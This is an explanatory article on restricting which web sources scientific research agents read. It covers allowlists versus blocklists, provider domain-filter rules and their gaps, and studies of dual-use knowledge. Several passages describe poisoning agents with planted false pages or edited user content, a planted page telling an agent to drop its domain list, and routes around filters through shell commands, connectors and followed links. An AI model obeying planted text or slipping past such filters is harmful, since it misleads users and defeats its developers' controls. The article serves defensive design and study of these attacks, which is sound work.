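# Allowlists and blocklists of sources for scientific research agents

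## Research agents and the two ways to limit what they read

A research agent is a language model that answers a question by repeatedly searching the web, reading pages and deciding what to look for next. OpenAI and Google both offer one called "Deep Research". Scientists use them to survey the literature, find a dataset or check a claim. Without restrictions, the agent can read whatever the search engine returns.

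Developers can limit what a research agent reads in two ways. An allowlist names the only sources the agent may reach, while a blocklist names the sources it may not reach and leaves the rest of the web open. Both usually identify websites by domain, such as arxiv.org.

### The loop

A research agent fetches documents repeatedly, whereas retrieval-augmented generation, an older technique, fetches one batch and has the model write from it. *Deep Research* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research agents, divides their work into four stages: planning, question developing (turning each part of the plan into search queries), web exploration and report generation.

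The agent explores in a loop, and *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes each turn as reasoning, action and observation. The model reasons over everything it has gathered, takes an action such as a search, and receives a result, which is added to its history for the next turn. To search, the agent sends a query and gets back a ranked list of links with short extracts. It can then fetch one of those pages and read it.

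Suppose a model is asked whether street lamps delay leaf fall in city trees. It first plans to find field measurements and a way to separate the effect of light from that of the city's warmth. Its first search returns ten links with extracts. Based on the extracts, it opens a journal article and a city's tree inventory but skips a gardening forum. The article reports that trees close to lamps kept their leaves longer, but does not include air temperatures. The model notes both points and searches for temperature data. It finds a satellite study of autumn in warm cities, then opens a dataset that the study cites. After several more turns, its notes cover the plan, and it writes a report with citations.

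Real runs vary a good deal in length. Wang and colleagues logged an open-source agent on six sets of medical questions, and its average ranged from about 6 to about 16 turns per question, depending on the set.

Because each page shapes the next query, a missing page can keep the agent from finding everything it would have led to, and a bad page can misdirect the rest of the run. No one knows beforehand which pages the agent will try to read, so a developer can't approve a reading list for each question and has to set a rule that works on pages nobody foresaw.

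### Why limit sources at this stage

A developer worried about dangerous knowledge might prefer to keep it out of the model altogether. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this with dual-use biology (legitimate science that someone could also use to cause serious harm). They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on text filtered to remove such material. Their strictest filter used a keyword list and removed about 8% of the documents in the main training set. The resulting ignorance withstood 10,000 steps of further training on some 300 million tokens (word fragments) of the relevant literature, and the team saw no damage to unrelated abilities.

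Filtering did not stop the models from using information they were given to read. The team wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and tested the models with and without the abstract. With the abstract, the filtered models performed well, as did the unfiltered one. Because the team supplied the passage, the result shows that a filtered model can use a page once it has one, whereas a research agent can also find the page.

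Later tests put a search tool in the model's hands, though they used unlearning, which suppresses knowledge in a finished model, where O'Brien and colleagues had filtered the training data. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools*, made a small model forget facts about public figures and about the Harry Potter books, then let it search:

| Facts to forget | Original model, no tools | After unlearning, no tools | After unlearning, with tools | Original model, with tools |
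|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public figures | 57.7 | 44.6 | 68.6 | 74.6 |
| Book facts | 37.9 | 9.7 | 29.8 | 43.3 |

Higher scores mean that more of the supposedly forgotten material appeared in the answers. On questions about public figures, the unlearned model with tools scored higher than the original model without them. These facts are harmless and widely available online, so these scores may overstate how easily an agent would recover scattered technical knowledge.

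Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, got a less clear result when they tested facts about fictitious authors and used a fixed offline collection instead of the web. Tool access lowered the average score on forgotten facts from 29.7 to 12.9, but it also lowered the score on facts the models were meant to keep, from 34.9 to 17.3. One of the two models often returned an empty answer. Because these agents used their search tool so badly, the results are little evidence of what a competent agent could recover.

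Some safeguards inside the model act on what it reads. O'Brien and colleagues tested circuit breaking, a form of extra training that scrambles the model's processing of hazardous text. It stopped models from answering when they were given the abstract, but failed when an attacker also trained them further. Refusal training is another option, but it may combine poorly with filtering of the training data. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that refusal training on health questions worked well when a filter had removed individual medical words and phrases from the models' training text. When the filter had removed whole documents, as in *Deep Ignorance*, the models refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

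The remaining option is to control which pages the agent receives. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) tests the safety of models that answer from retrieved documents. Every model gave harmful answers most often when one of the documents contained the harmful answer, even if that document came from a source as respectable as Wikipedia. The models behaved most safely when the documents were safe and irrelevant. The danger therefore came from particular pages, which a developer who controls the search tool can withhold.

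O'Brien and colleagues object to this concern on the grounds that a person can use the same search tool to find the same information without the model, so the model adds little. That seems right for a fact on one page under an obvious title, but it is less convincing when the answer has to be pieced together from many pages, which is the work research agents do.

They also point to an advantage of control at this stage. A company that runs its model on its own servers could open databases of dual-use material only to trusted users, whereas a model that never learned the material can't use it to help anyone, including vaccine researchers. None of this helps once a developer has released a model for download, which is the case Chen and colleagues assume, because whoever deploys the model picks the tools and can discard any list.

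### The page nobody has judged

Allowlists and blocklists both admit sources the developer has approved and refuse those the developer has rejected. They differ on sources the developer hasn't reviewed, which an allowlist refuses and a blocklist admits. Since no developer has reviewed more than a small fraction of the web, this default applies to most pages.

The distinction between allowlists and blocklists, also known by the older names "whitelists" and "blacklists", comes from computer security. *Guide to Application Whitelisting* (Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2015), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), contrasts antivirus software, which blocks known bad programs and permits all others, with whitelisting, which permits only known good programs. NIST's glossary describes the allowlist policy as "default deny all or allow by exception" and applies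 it to websites as well as software.

Sedgewick and colleagues use a third term, graylist, for items not yet established as good or bad. They suggest asking the user about such an item or alerting an administrator. A research agent could do the same, but it may encounter unjudged sites on every turn, and stopping for each one would make the run much less useful.

Developers mostly judge whole sites rather than the individual pages that agents read. A paper posted this morning on an approved site therefore passes an allowlist even though nobody has judged the paper.

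### Two kinds of hazard

A page can be hazardous because its information is true or because it is false. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, calls the first kind an information hazard, a risk that comes from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Dual-use content is of this kind, because the agent reports it accurately and the harm comes from what the user then does.

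Wrong or planted content can mislead the agent itself. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote false but credible documents for 100 research tasks and inserted them into the search results of several agents. On average, 54.7% of reports endorsed the false conclusion when a false document was present, and none did when it was absent. The documents were not especially subtle, since five models had all classified each one as misleading when asked to check it with a search engine. Three of those models powered most of the agents tested, so the agents had the means to catch the error but often didn't use them.

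Agents adopted the false conclusion almost as often when the false material was near the bottom of the search results (64.5% of reports) as when it was near the top (66.2%). Ranking a doubtful source lower is therefore a poor substitute for removing it.

An attacker also doesn't need their own site. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) found in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* that agents return repeatedly to a few pages that anyone can edit. Excluding such pages blocked the attack but made the reports worse.

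A list that protects an agent against planted text can fail to protect it against dual-use content, and the reverse is also true. An allowlist of journals and scientific databases should keep out a good deal of planted text, because outsiders cannot easily write there. It gives much less protection against dual-use content, because accurate but dangerous papers also appear in reputable sources, including preprint servers. A blocklist of sites known for dangerous instructions leaves the agent open to a false paper on an unknown site.

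### Coverage and exposure

Two fractions make the trade-off measurable. Let N be the set of pages a task needs, H the set of hazardous pages, and R the set of pages the agent can reach under a given list. Then

coverage = |N ∩ R| / |N|

exposure = |H ∩ R| / |H|

where the bars count the pages in a set and ∩ picks out the pages that two sets share. Coverage is the share of needed pages that the agent can reach, and exposure is the share of hazardous pages that it can reach. An agent with the whole web has 100% of both, and an agent with no web access has 0% of both.

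Here is an invented example. A task needs 20 pages, and the web holds 200 hazardous ones.

| | Needed pages within reach | Coverage | Hazardous pages within reach | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allowlist | 14 of 20 | 70% | 30 of 200 | 15% |
| Blocklist | 19 of 20 | 95% | 80 of 200 | 40% |

The blocklist misses fewer needed pages, but the allowlist leaves fewer hazardous pages within reach. The table doesn't show which matters more, so the developer has to weigh the two errors. Let a be the harm from missing one needed page and b the harm from leaving one hazardous page within reach. The total harm is then 6a + 30b for the allowlist and a + 80b for the blocklist. These are equal when 5a = 50b, so that missing a needed page is ten times as harmful as leaving a hazardous one within reach. The blocklist is less harmful overall when the ratio is higher than ten, and the allowlist is when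 it is lower.

For the question about street lamps, a missing study matters far more than a hazardous page, so the ratio is probably far above ten. For an agent that answers strangers' questions about viruses, it could be far below ten.

Comparing percentages can hide this choice. The blocklist raises coverage by 25 points, or 5 needed pages, and exposure by 25 points, or 50 hazardous pages. Anyone who treats these increases as balancing out is judging that one needed page is worth admitting ten hazardous ones.

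These fractions are rough measures. Exposure counts the pages the agent could open, but in a run of a dozen turns it will open only a few of them. Exposure also gives a vague remark the same weight as a detailed protocol. N and H can overlap. If 2 of the 20 needed pages are dual-use papers, any list with zero exposure must block them, so its coverage cannot exceed 90%.

The two kinds of hazard also need separate counts. Suppose that 50 of the 200 hazardous pages are dual-use and 150 are false. Suppose also that the allowlist, being full of scientific publishers, reaches 25 of the dual-use pages (50%) and 5 of the false ones (about 3%), while the blocklist reaches 20 and 60 (40% of each). Combined exposure is still 15% for the allowlist and 40% for the blocklist, which favours the allowlist, but a developer concerned only with dual-use content would now find the blocklist better on both measures.

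## How domain filters work in search APIs

A developer switches on the web search tool in a request to a model provider's API (application programming interface, the set of requests the provider's servers accept) and sets an allowlist or blocklist as an option on that tool. The provider applies the list whenever the model searches. As of late 2026, the rules for what counts as a match differ between providers, and sometimes between the search step and the fetch step at the same provider.

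### Anthropic: one list, two matching rules

Anthropic's search tool takes either `allowed_domains` or `blocked_domains`. According to Anthropic's *Web search tool*, a request that contains both gets a 400 (bad request) error. According to Anthropic's *Server tools*, an entry covers a domain and all its subdomains, so `example.com` also covers `docs.example.com`. An entry for `docs.example.com` covers only that subdomain.

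Because a developer can use an allowlist or a blocklist but not both, they can't approve a large site and then exclude one part of it. A developer who trusts all of `nih.gov` except one subdomain has to allowlist every other subdomain separately.

Wildcards, where an asterisk stands for any text, may appear only in the path, the part of an address after the domain. `example.com/*/articles` is valid, while `*.example.com` and `ex*.com` produce a 400 error. Subdomains don't need a wildcard, since the plain entry `example.com` already covers them, but a blocklist can't catch a family of similarly named spam sites with one pattern.

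Entries with a path are where the two steps diverge. The search step honours them, but the fetch step compares only the domain, so an entry with a path never matches a fetched page. Suppose a university hosts a journal at `example.edu/journal` and a forum at `example.edu/forum`:

| The only entry | Search step | Fetch step |
|---|---|---|
| Allowlist: `example.edu/journal` | Returns only journal pages | Refuses every page, including the journal's |
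| Blocklist: `example.edu/forum` | Leaves out forum pages | Opens forum pages |

With the allowlist, the agent finds the right articles but can't open them, which the developer will probably notice on the first run. The blocklist's failure is much harder to notice, because everything appears to work until the agent opens a forum page.

An agent can still reach a forum that the search filter hides. Anthropic's fetch tool opens only URLs that have already appeared in the conversation, which stops the model from making one up. URLs in earlier fetch results count, so an agent that fetches a journal article linking to a forum thread can then open the thread.

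The remedy is to use whole domains at the fetch step, but this makes both allowlists and blocklists less precise. Allowing `example.edu` to reach its journal also lets the agent follow links into its forum, and blocking the domain to exclude the forum also excludes the journal. Anthropic's fetch documentation from early 2026 described paths as supported, so lists written at that time may contain path entries that do nothing or block everything.

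The search and fetch steps both need a list. A blocklist on the fetch step alone doesn't keep extracts from blocked sites out of search results, and if only the search step has a list, the agent can still follow links from approved pages to any site.

Anthropic also warns about lookalike characters. A Cyrillic "а" in `amazon.com` looks the same as the Latin letter but makes a different domain. A blocklist lets the lookalike through unless someone has listed it. An allowlist excludes it, but if the developer pastes the lookalike into the list by mistake instead of the real domain, the filter allows the fake site and blocks the real one.

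An administrator can set domain restrictions for a whole organisation in Anthropic's Console, the website where customers manage their accounts. Anthropic gives no fixed maximum list length, but a search can fail with the error `request_too_large`, which Anthropic says is typically caused by a long domain list. The response containing this error still has the status code 200, which means success, so a program that checks only the status code will treat the failed search as a completed one.

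### OpenAI: two lists, a cache and a log

OpenAI allows up to 100 domains in each list, and each entry also covers its subdomains. In the Responses API, the filters work with the current `web_search` tool but not the older preview tool. Chat Completions, an earlier API that many programs still use, doesn't support them. The newer Agents API has an allowlist of up to 100 domains, but OpenAI's *Web search* describes no blocklist for it.

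A separate setting, `external_web_access`, restricts the tool to pages that OpenAI has already cached or indexed. This stops the agent from contacting outside sites during the run and may keep out a page planted an hour ago, but it doesn't block a hazardous page already in the cache. The preview tool ignores the setting, so a developer who combines the two gets live web access without warning.

OpenAI's API can also return a log of every address the model consulted. This log is often longer than the list of citations, and a page can influence an answer without being cited. A developer can check the log against the allowlist or blocklist after each run, but by then the model has already read any disallowed pages in it.

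OpenAI illustrates the filters with a question about how doctors use semaglutide to treat diabetes. The example allows PubMed, ClinicalTrials.gov, the World Health Organization (WHO), the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). It also blocks Reddit, Quora and Wikipedia.

The blocklist has no effect here. The agent can reach only pages that are on the allowlist and not on the blocklist. Reddit, Quora and Wikipedia are not among the five approved sites, so the allowlist already excludes them.

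Adding a blocklist to an allowlist does help when a blocked entry lies inside an allowed one, as with the `nih.gov` exception that Anthropic's rules make awkward. The blocklist can also keep unwanted sites out if a colleague deletes the allowlist or the software fails to apply it. Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models on its cloud, uses nearly the same example but blocks `en.wikipedia.org` and `www.reddit.com`. If an entry for a subdomain covers only that subdomain, as at Anthropic, this blocklist would let through Wikipedia in every language except English.

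Under the same reading, the example allowlist is narrower than it looks. It includes `www.fda.gov`, but the FDA keeps drug labels, including those for semaglutide, on a different subdomain. PubMed mostly holds abstracts, and its sister archive of free full-text papers, PubMed Central, has a separate address, so the agent could learn that a trial exists but be unable to open the paper. Listing `fda.gov` and `nih.gov` would fix both problems, but it would also admit everything else those agencies publish.

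### Other providers

In August 2026, Amazon's cloud division, AWS, gave the search tool in its agent platform, AgentCore, domain lists that a program can change with every search. AWS's *Domain and publish date filters for Web Search on AgentCore* gives the rules. Exa, which sells a search engine for AI agents, extended its lists to paths and subdomains in *Domain Path Filter Support* (2025). Google Cloud's *Grounding with Exa web search* gives a limit of 1,200 domains for Exa's allowlist, and Novita AI, which resells Exa's service, gives the same limit for both the allowlist and the blocklist. The details for the search company Perplexity come from TanStack, a code library that connects to it.

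| Provider | Lists in one request | Maximum length | What an entry can match |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS (AgentCore) | Either or both | 100 per list | Domain |
| Exa | Either or both | 1,200 per list | Domain, path or subdomain wildcard |
| Microsoft | Either or both | 100 for the allowlist | Domain with its subdomains |
| Perplexity | One only | 20 | Hostname, path or top-level domain (such as `.gov`) |

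Perplexity uses a single field for both allowlists and blocklists and marks blocked sites with a minus sign. If a developer tries to block one site but forgets the minus sign, the agent can search only that site.

When a list is longer than the provider's limit, an allowlist has to leave out some approved sites, and a blocklist has to let through some sites known to be hazardous. If the provider accepts a new list for each search, a program can get around the allowlist limit by splitting the list. With 150 approved sites and a limit of 100, it can search the first 100, then the other 50, and combine the results.

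Splitting a list across searches doesn't work for blocklists. If one search blocks the first 100 sites and another blocks the remaining 50, each can return pages that the other blocks, so the combined results may include pages from all 150 sites. The program would have to remove those pages itself before passing the results to the model.

Developers also can't move a list between providers without checking it. Exa accepts `*.substack.com`, but Anthropic rejects it as invalid, which at least produces an error. LiteLLM, which gives developers a common interface to many services, listed its domain filter as "ignored" for searches run on AgentCore. That description predates AWS's August filters, and LiteLLM may now pass its filter to them, but it shows how a filter can be lost between the developer's code and the search engine. Without the filter, the agent searches the open web, whether the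 list was an allowlist or a blocklist.

The fetch step has a similar gap. Posit's *tool_web_fetch* function works with both Claude and Google's Gemini, but only Claude supports its allowlist. Someone who switches from Claude to Gemini could lose the restriction.

### Who controls the list

A list restricts searches reliably only if the developer controls it. In AgentCore, each search call includes the lists, and an agent can write those calls itself. In one AWS example, a company has 200 customers, each with its own approved sources. The program puts the customer's list in the model's instructions and tells the model to include it in every search. AWS warns that this "isn't hard enforcement", because it depends on the model following instructions. The model might leave out the list after reading a planted page that tells it to search elsewhere.

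AWS's answer is to let an administrator set lists that no search call can override. It combines the administrator's lists with those in the call as follows:

allowlist in force = administrator's allowlist ∩ call's allowlist

blocklist in force = administrator's blocklist ∪ call's blocklist

Here ∪ denotes all domains on either list. A call can narrow the set of domains the agent can search but can't widen it. If the administrator allows sites a, b and c and the call allows b, c and d, the agent can search only b and c, and AWS drops d without returning an error. If the administrator blocks x and the call blocks y, the agent can search neither.

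The case I would test, as a developer, is a pair of allowlists with no domain in common.

 It should return nothing, but software that treated an empty list as no list would search the whole web.

When a filter is active, AWS also discards results whose domain it can't recognise. Its date filter likewise drops pages with no recognisable publication date. That is a sensible default for news, but a scientist could miss an undated dataset or an old species catalogue.

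Microsoft gives administrators less precise control, letting them switch search on or off for a whole subscription. AWS has a second search tool, built into Bedrock for OpenAI's models. AWS's *Web Search* covers permissions and a cached index for that tool, but no domain lists. AWS's two search tools have almost the same name, so it is worth checking which one an agent uses.

### Documented and observed behaviour

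These descriptions come from the providers, and there is little independent testing of the filters. The most specific complaint is a developer's thread on OpenAI's forum, *Web_search filters.blocked_domains appears to be ignored in some cases*. The developer gave GPT-5.4 mini, a small model, the web addresses of companies and asked for basic information about them. Blocked domains appeared in the log of sources in 13 of 213 tests (6.1%). The developer was using the current tool and had listed fewer than 100 domains in the correct format.

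A rate of 6.1% sounds low, but a research agent searches many times. If each search had that chance of a leak, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak in 20 searches would be

1 − (1 − 0.061)^20 ≈ 0.72

or about 72%.

The developer's other test runs produced 5 or 65 leaks, which casts doubt on whether leaks occur independently. If each test leaked independently at a rate of 6.1%, a run of 213 tests would nearly always produce between 6 and 20 leaks. Assuming the other runs were the same size, 65 is far outside that range, so something made leaks more common in some runs than in others.

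Searches within one research task are also alike. If the filter mishandles a blocked site's address and lets the site through, it will probably do so again on the next related query, while a task on another subject never encounters that site. This clustering lowers the chance that a given task has any leak. In the extreme case, where a task leaks on every search or on none, the chance is 6.1% instead of 72%. The average stays at about 1.2 leaks per task, but a few tasks would have nearly all the leaks.

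It isn't clear whether OpenAI fixed the leak. Someone who replied in the thread could not reproduce it, and the developer later reported that it had not recurred in two or three further runs of the workflow. Those runs are strong evidence that something had changed if each covered all 213 tests, but almost none if each was a single query, since three queries in a row would show no leak 83% of the time even at the old rate. The developer was also no longer sure what the log of sources contained, and did not establish whether the blocked pages had affected any answers.

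The thread did confirm a smaller fault in OpenAI's Python library, which left `blocked_domains` out of its definition of the search tool although the API accepts it. In November 2026, OpenAI's examples still included a note that the published TypeScript library omits the filter. The examples work around this, but a developer who relied on the library's definitions could reasonably conclude that the API didn't support blocklists.

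*Key Findings for OpenAI Web Search, Raw*, by an independent tester, records several rounds of tests in which an allowlist worked once and a blocklist never worked. The API rejected the other requests with errors. The tests themselves caused some of the errors, because they at first used parameter names that OpenAI doesn't recognise and in places used the preview tool, which officially has no filters. These mistakes don't explain all of the results, because the errors continued after the tester switched to the current tool, and the one success came on the preview tool. Most of the tests used GPT-4o, an old model, and they don't show whether the same requests would fail on a current one.

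These errors are less worrying than the leaks, because a rejected request returns no pages and the developer knows about it, while a leak goes unnoticed unless someone reads the log. An easy precaution is to ask the agent several times, in different words, for something that only a blocked site has, and then look for that site in the log. The test is worth repeating whenever the model, the tool version or the code library changes.

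### What the filter does not govern

Even a domain filter that works perfectly covers only the tools it belongs to. According to Anthropic's *Tools*, an agent built with the company's managed service gets eight tools by default, including web search, web fetch, file tools and Bash, which runs commands on a computer. The domain lists apply only to the two web tools. If the computer has an open internet connection, a one-line Bash command can download a page from a site that both web tools are set to block.

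Blocking that route requires a second list that filters network traffic. Anthropic's desktop app has a list of allowed network hosts that covers web fetch and shell commands but not web search or connectors. For agents on AWS that browse the web or run code, AWS's *Control which domains your AI agents can access* (2026) recommends a network firewall that filters traffic by domain. The developer must then keep both lists consistent, because a site removed from one may still be allowed by the other.

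Content from excluded domains can also reach the agent through connectors, which link it to outside services such as a literature database, a shared drive or a laboratory notebook, often using a standard called the Model Context Protocol. The search tool's domain list doesn't apply to text from connectors because that text doesn't pass through the search tool. The agent can therefore read a dubious web page that a colleague has saved to the shared drive or a user has pasted into the conversation.

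Finally, the model may not search at all. Anthropic says that Claude answers directly when a question is about stable knowledge, including "science fundamentals". OpenAI lets a developer force a search, but the model can still add what it remembers to what it finds. An allowlist of five medical sites therefore doesn't guarantee that an answer comes from those sites, and neither kind of list can withhold dual-use knowledge that the model learned in training.

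## The case for an allowlist and the case for a blocklist

Supporters of allowlists argue that nobody can list every bad page, that most scientific evidence is on a limited number of hosts, and that people can check and defend a short list. Supporters of blocklists argue that discovery depends on scattered and unexpected sources, and that few pages are hazardous. They also argue that allowlists favour large publishers, established fields and work in English, and that nobody notices when a filter wrongly hides a page. Most of these claims are compatible, so the dispute is largely about how much each one matters for a given task.

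### For an allowlist: nobody can list every bad page

An allowlist refuses any source that is not on it. Saltzer and Schroeder argued for this kind of default in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 computer security paper, and credited the idea to E. Glaser, who suggested it in 1965. They argued that the designers of a large system will give some objects too little thought, and that it is safer if nobody can reach those objects by default. The web is an extreme case of such a system. Levchenko (2017) still used their page to teach the idea in *Principles*, a set of university lecture slides.

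Ranum (2005), a firewall designer, made the argument more bluntly in *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security*. Ranum ranked "default permit", the policy of allowing everything that hasn't been banned, first and "enumerating badness", keeping a list of everything known to be harmful, second. Antivirus software of the time recognised more than 75,000 viruses, while Ranum had about 30 legitimate programs installed. Listing those 30 and refusing everything else is less work, and it also stops new viruses. Anyone who lists the bad programs instead has to keep up with new threats (200 to 700 a month, by the estimates Ranum quotes) and is exposed to each one until the list is updated.

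Ten years later, Sedgewick and colleagues took a milder version of this view in their guide for NIST. They write that allowlists can be much better than antivirus software at stopping unknown malware, because attackers increasingly tailor malware to a particular target. They strongly recommend allowlists for high-risk computers, where security matters more than unrestricted use.

People who ran computer systems were less convinced. Miessler, a security writer, called listing only the good a great idea but impractical for administrators, who maintain software they didn't write and have little power to change. In Silicon UK's *Whitelisting is good for ATMs, not so good for humans*, Carey Nachenberg of Symantec pointed out that users install programs from hundreds of thousands of vendors, and called a complete, current list "all but impossible" for the average company. Symantec sold antivirus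 software, so Nachenberg had a commercial interest in making this argument. Ranum had already answered this kind of complaint by arguing that a technology chief who doesn't know what the company's computers are running can't plan their capacity or security.

That reply works better for office computers than for research. Ranum's 30 programs were already installed, so an administrator could find them by looking. Nobody can list a research agent's sources this way before it runs. Ranum's web example has the same limit. On an online banking project, Ranum persuaded the client to accept only requests that matched a complete list of correctly formed addresses and to divert all others. The client could write that list because it owned the website.

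Sedgewick and colleagues likewise consider allowlists most practical on centrally managed computers with a steady workload, such as a public kiosk that runs only a web browser. An agent that looks up drug doses all day has a similarly steady workload, unlike one that explores a new question.

The argument also fits planted text better than dual-use content. Someone who plants false pages can get around a blocklist by registering a new domain, much as virus writers change their code to get around antivirus software. A blocklist of dual-use papers will become outdated as new ones appear, but the researchers who publish them usually aren't trying to evade it, and the papers stay where the journal published them.

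### For an allowlist: most evidence sits on a limited number of hosts

Listing hosts instead of pages keeps an allowlist short. Sedgewick and colleagues describe the same shortcut for software, where an organisation can approve a publisher and then update its list only when it adds a publisher or an existing one changes its signature key. This assumes that everything from a trusted publisher deserves trust, and they warn that the assumption "may be faulty". Listing hosts is worthwhile only if a manageable number of them covers most of what scientists need to read.

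Medicine is the best case for an allowlist, and OpenEvidence, a US company that answers doctors' questions from the medical literature, has built its business on one. In Healthcare Brew's *OpenEvidence offers ‘ChatGPT for doctors’ and learns only from verified medical journals* (2025), its chief medical officer, Travis Zack, complained that a general model's information could come from the *New England Journal of Medicine* or from Reddit. OpenEvidence had full access to that journal and to the JAMA Network's journals, and also drew on PubMed, the FDA and the CDC. In 2026 it added more than 400 journals and books through a partnership with Wiley (*Wiley and OpenEvidence Partner to Deliver Trusted Research to Physicians*, 2026), and then peer-reviewed content through an agreement with Springer Nature (*Springer Nature and OpenEvidence announce agreement to maximise exposure of trusted findings*,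 2026). The founders call their principle "gold in, gold out". By June 2026 more than 950,000 US clinicians had used the service to ask questions, according to *OpenEvidence* (2026), a French-language account of a study in *JAMA*.

Some clinicians make the same case for ordinary search tools. In *Evaluating Web Retrieval–Assisted Large Language Models With and Without Whitelisting*, Masanneck, Epping and colleagues (2025) restricted a commercial search assistant to two neurology domains and found that its answers improved. They called source control a "pragmatic safety lever". This is attractive because a hospital can do it by changing a setting, without training a model or building a database.

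Neurology may be unusually well suited to the approach. Masanneck and colleagues assume that their list worked because the field has well-defined, high-quality guidelines, and they expect the benefit in other fields to depend on the quality and availability of guidelines. No guideline body covers the question about street lamps and leaf fall, and one useful source for it was a city's tree inventory, which no scientific publisher hosts. Masanneck and colleagues propose a separate program that chooses a list for each question, but that program would have to judge which sources a question needs before anyone had searched for the answer.

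Even in medicine, journals don't contain all the evidence. Cochrane, an international organisation, publishes systematic reviews, which try to find and weigh all the studies on a question. Information specialist Carol Lefebvre (2017) explains in *10 things you may not know about the Cochrane Library* that these reviews use trial results from journals as well as unpublished results from trial registers and from clinical study reports, the long documents that drug companies prepare for regulators.

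An agent that reads only approved sources can still get the results of a broad search if those sources include systematic reviews. OpenEvidence's agreement with Wiley, for example, includes Cochrane's reviews, and the reviewers have already searched the registers and looked for unpublished trials. This works for any question that someone has reviewed recently, but not for one that nobody has reviewed, and reviews go out of date. Cochrane's *Searching for studies* requires reviewers to rerun their searches within the 12 months before publication, but a trial that appears afterwards won't be included until the next update.

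### For an allowlist: people can check a short list

A hospital committee can read a list of fifty domains and debate each one, which it could not do for the open web. If an answer is wrong, the developer can say which sources the agent could use and why they were on the list. Masanneck and colleagues note that Prof. Valmed, the first product of its kind to be certified as a medical device in Europe, gained that certification through traceable evidence links, and they see the same mechanism in restricted web search. Zack uses the phrase "trust, but verify" to describe how OpenEvidence also lets doctors open the papers behind an answer.

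Outsiders can check a source list only if its owner lets them see it. UBC Wiki's *Open Evidence* notes that, as of 2026, librarians cannot access OpenEvidence, although assessing medical databases is part of their job. A library guide from Quinnipiac University compares OpenEvidence with UpToDate, an older reference work for doctors. Experts write UpToDate's articles, and its editorial policy describes the types of databases they search, whereas an AI tool writes OpenEvidence's answers and no expert reviews them.

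Apple approves every program that runs on an iPhone. Schneier (2011), in *Schneier-Ranum Face-Off on Whitelisting and Blacklisting*, thought companies do this mainly to control the market, while selling it partly as security. The owner of an approved list of scientific sources could have similar motives, particularly if publishers earn money from being on it.

A supporter of allowlists can fairly reply that these are complaints about secrecy and commercial control. A developer who sets fifty domains in an API request can publish all fifty. But readers can learn only where an answer came from by looking at a public list. Approved sources include both weak and strong studies, and in July 2026 OpenEvidence (2026) announced a feature that grades the evidence behind each answer. A *JAMA* editorial, which the French-language article describes, warned that a citation doesn't guarantee that the AI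 has interpreted the source correctly or that the source applies to the patient. The overall quality of literature-only products is also in dispute. JMIR, a publisher of digital health research, reports that OpenEvidence demanded the retraction of a study that compared it with general models.

### For a blocklist: discovery depends on unexpected sources

Supporters of blocklists can point to how experts search when missing a study would be serious. Cochrane wants searches to be "as extensive as possible", partly to reduce publication bias, the distortion that arises when studies with disappointing results never reach a journal. Its standards send reviewers to a wide range of places, some of which a developer could put on an allowlist and some not:

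| Where reviewers should look | Cochrane's standard | Could a developer list it beforehand? |
|---|---|---|
| MEDLINE, Embase and Cochrane's own register | Mandatory | Yes |
| Trial registers | Mandatory | Yes |
| Reference lists of the studies found | Mandatory | In part, since a reference can lead to any site |
| Regional and specialist databases | Highly desirable | Yes, if the developer knows of them |
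| Reports, theses and conference abstracts | Highly desirable | In part, since many organisations host them |
| People who know of unpublished studies | Highly desirable | No |

PRINTEGER's *Searches for evidence* gives the example of a Cochrane review of influenza drugs that assessed regulatory documents as well as published trials. Verberne, Piroi and Hanbury (2026), in *Domain-specific Information Retrieval*, warn that missing documents in a systematic review could lead to a wrong conclusion about a treatment, and so to worse care for patients. They don't think every search needs this much effort. A web-style search over a restricted collection, such as Google's tool for academic papers, gives a scientist a quick overview of a narrow area but falls far short of what a systematic review requires.

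An allowlist supporter could argue that Cochrane's standards may support a longer allowlist more than they support the open web, since half the rows in the table are databases and registers that a developer could add. Cochrane also tells reviewers to avoid the NOT operator where possible, because a search that excludes every record containing some word can accidentally remove relevant studies. A blocklist carries the same risk because it excludes every result from a listed domain.

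The other half of the table is still hard to cover with an allowlist. A thesis may be in any university's repository, and an approved paper may cite a government report on a site that nobody thought to list. An agent with a blocklist can reach both unless the list includes their hosts.

Librarians who favour open shelves make a related argument. In a library with closed stacks, readers ask for a book by title and staff fetch it, so they never come across the better book next to it. A research agent that can't follow an unexpected lead loses out in the same way. This is a weaker argument against selection itself, because librarians chose the books on the open shelves too. It supports giving readers a large collection to explore, which a broad allowlist could also do.

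### For a blocklist: few pages are hazardous

Schneier observes that blocklists are common in places where almost everyone is welcome. A casino admits anyone who isn't in its black book of banned gamblers, and it would lose most of its business if it required every visitor to apply first. The web looks similar to most scientists. Nearly all pages about soil chemistry or bird migration are harmless, so refusing unknown pages to avoid a few bad ones doesn't seem worthwhile.

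The trouble with this argument is that agents don't open pages at random. Suppose that one page in 10,000 is hazardous and that an agent opens 30 pages. If it picked them at random, the chance of opening at least one hazardous page would be

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^30 ≈ 0.003

or 0.3%. But an attacker writes a planted page to match the queries that agents are likely to send, and a user who asks about a dangerous technique is in effect asking the search engine for dangerous pages. If one in ten of the pages it opens is hazardous, the chance becomes

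1 − (1 − 0.1)^30 ≈ 0.96

or 96%. The share of hazardous pages on the web as a whole therefore says little about a particular task. Schneier's casino has another advantage over the developer: a banned gambler can't easily get a new face, while the owner of a blocked site can buy a new domain for a few dollars.

Blocklist supporters can accept all of this and still defend blocklists for ordinary science. Few people have a reason to plant false pages about leaf fall, and answering a question about it doesn't require dangerous information. For such questions, false or dangerous pages may be nearly as rare in the search results as on the web overall. The case for blocklists is much weaker for questions about drugs with large markets, where someone profits from a false answer, or about viruses, where an accurate answer may be dangerous.

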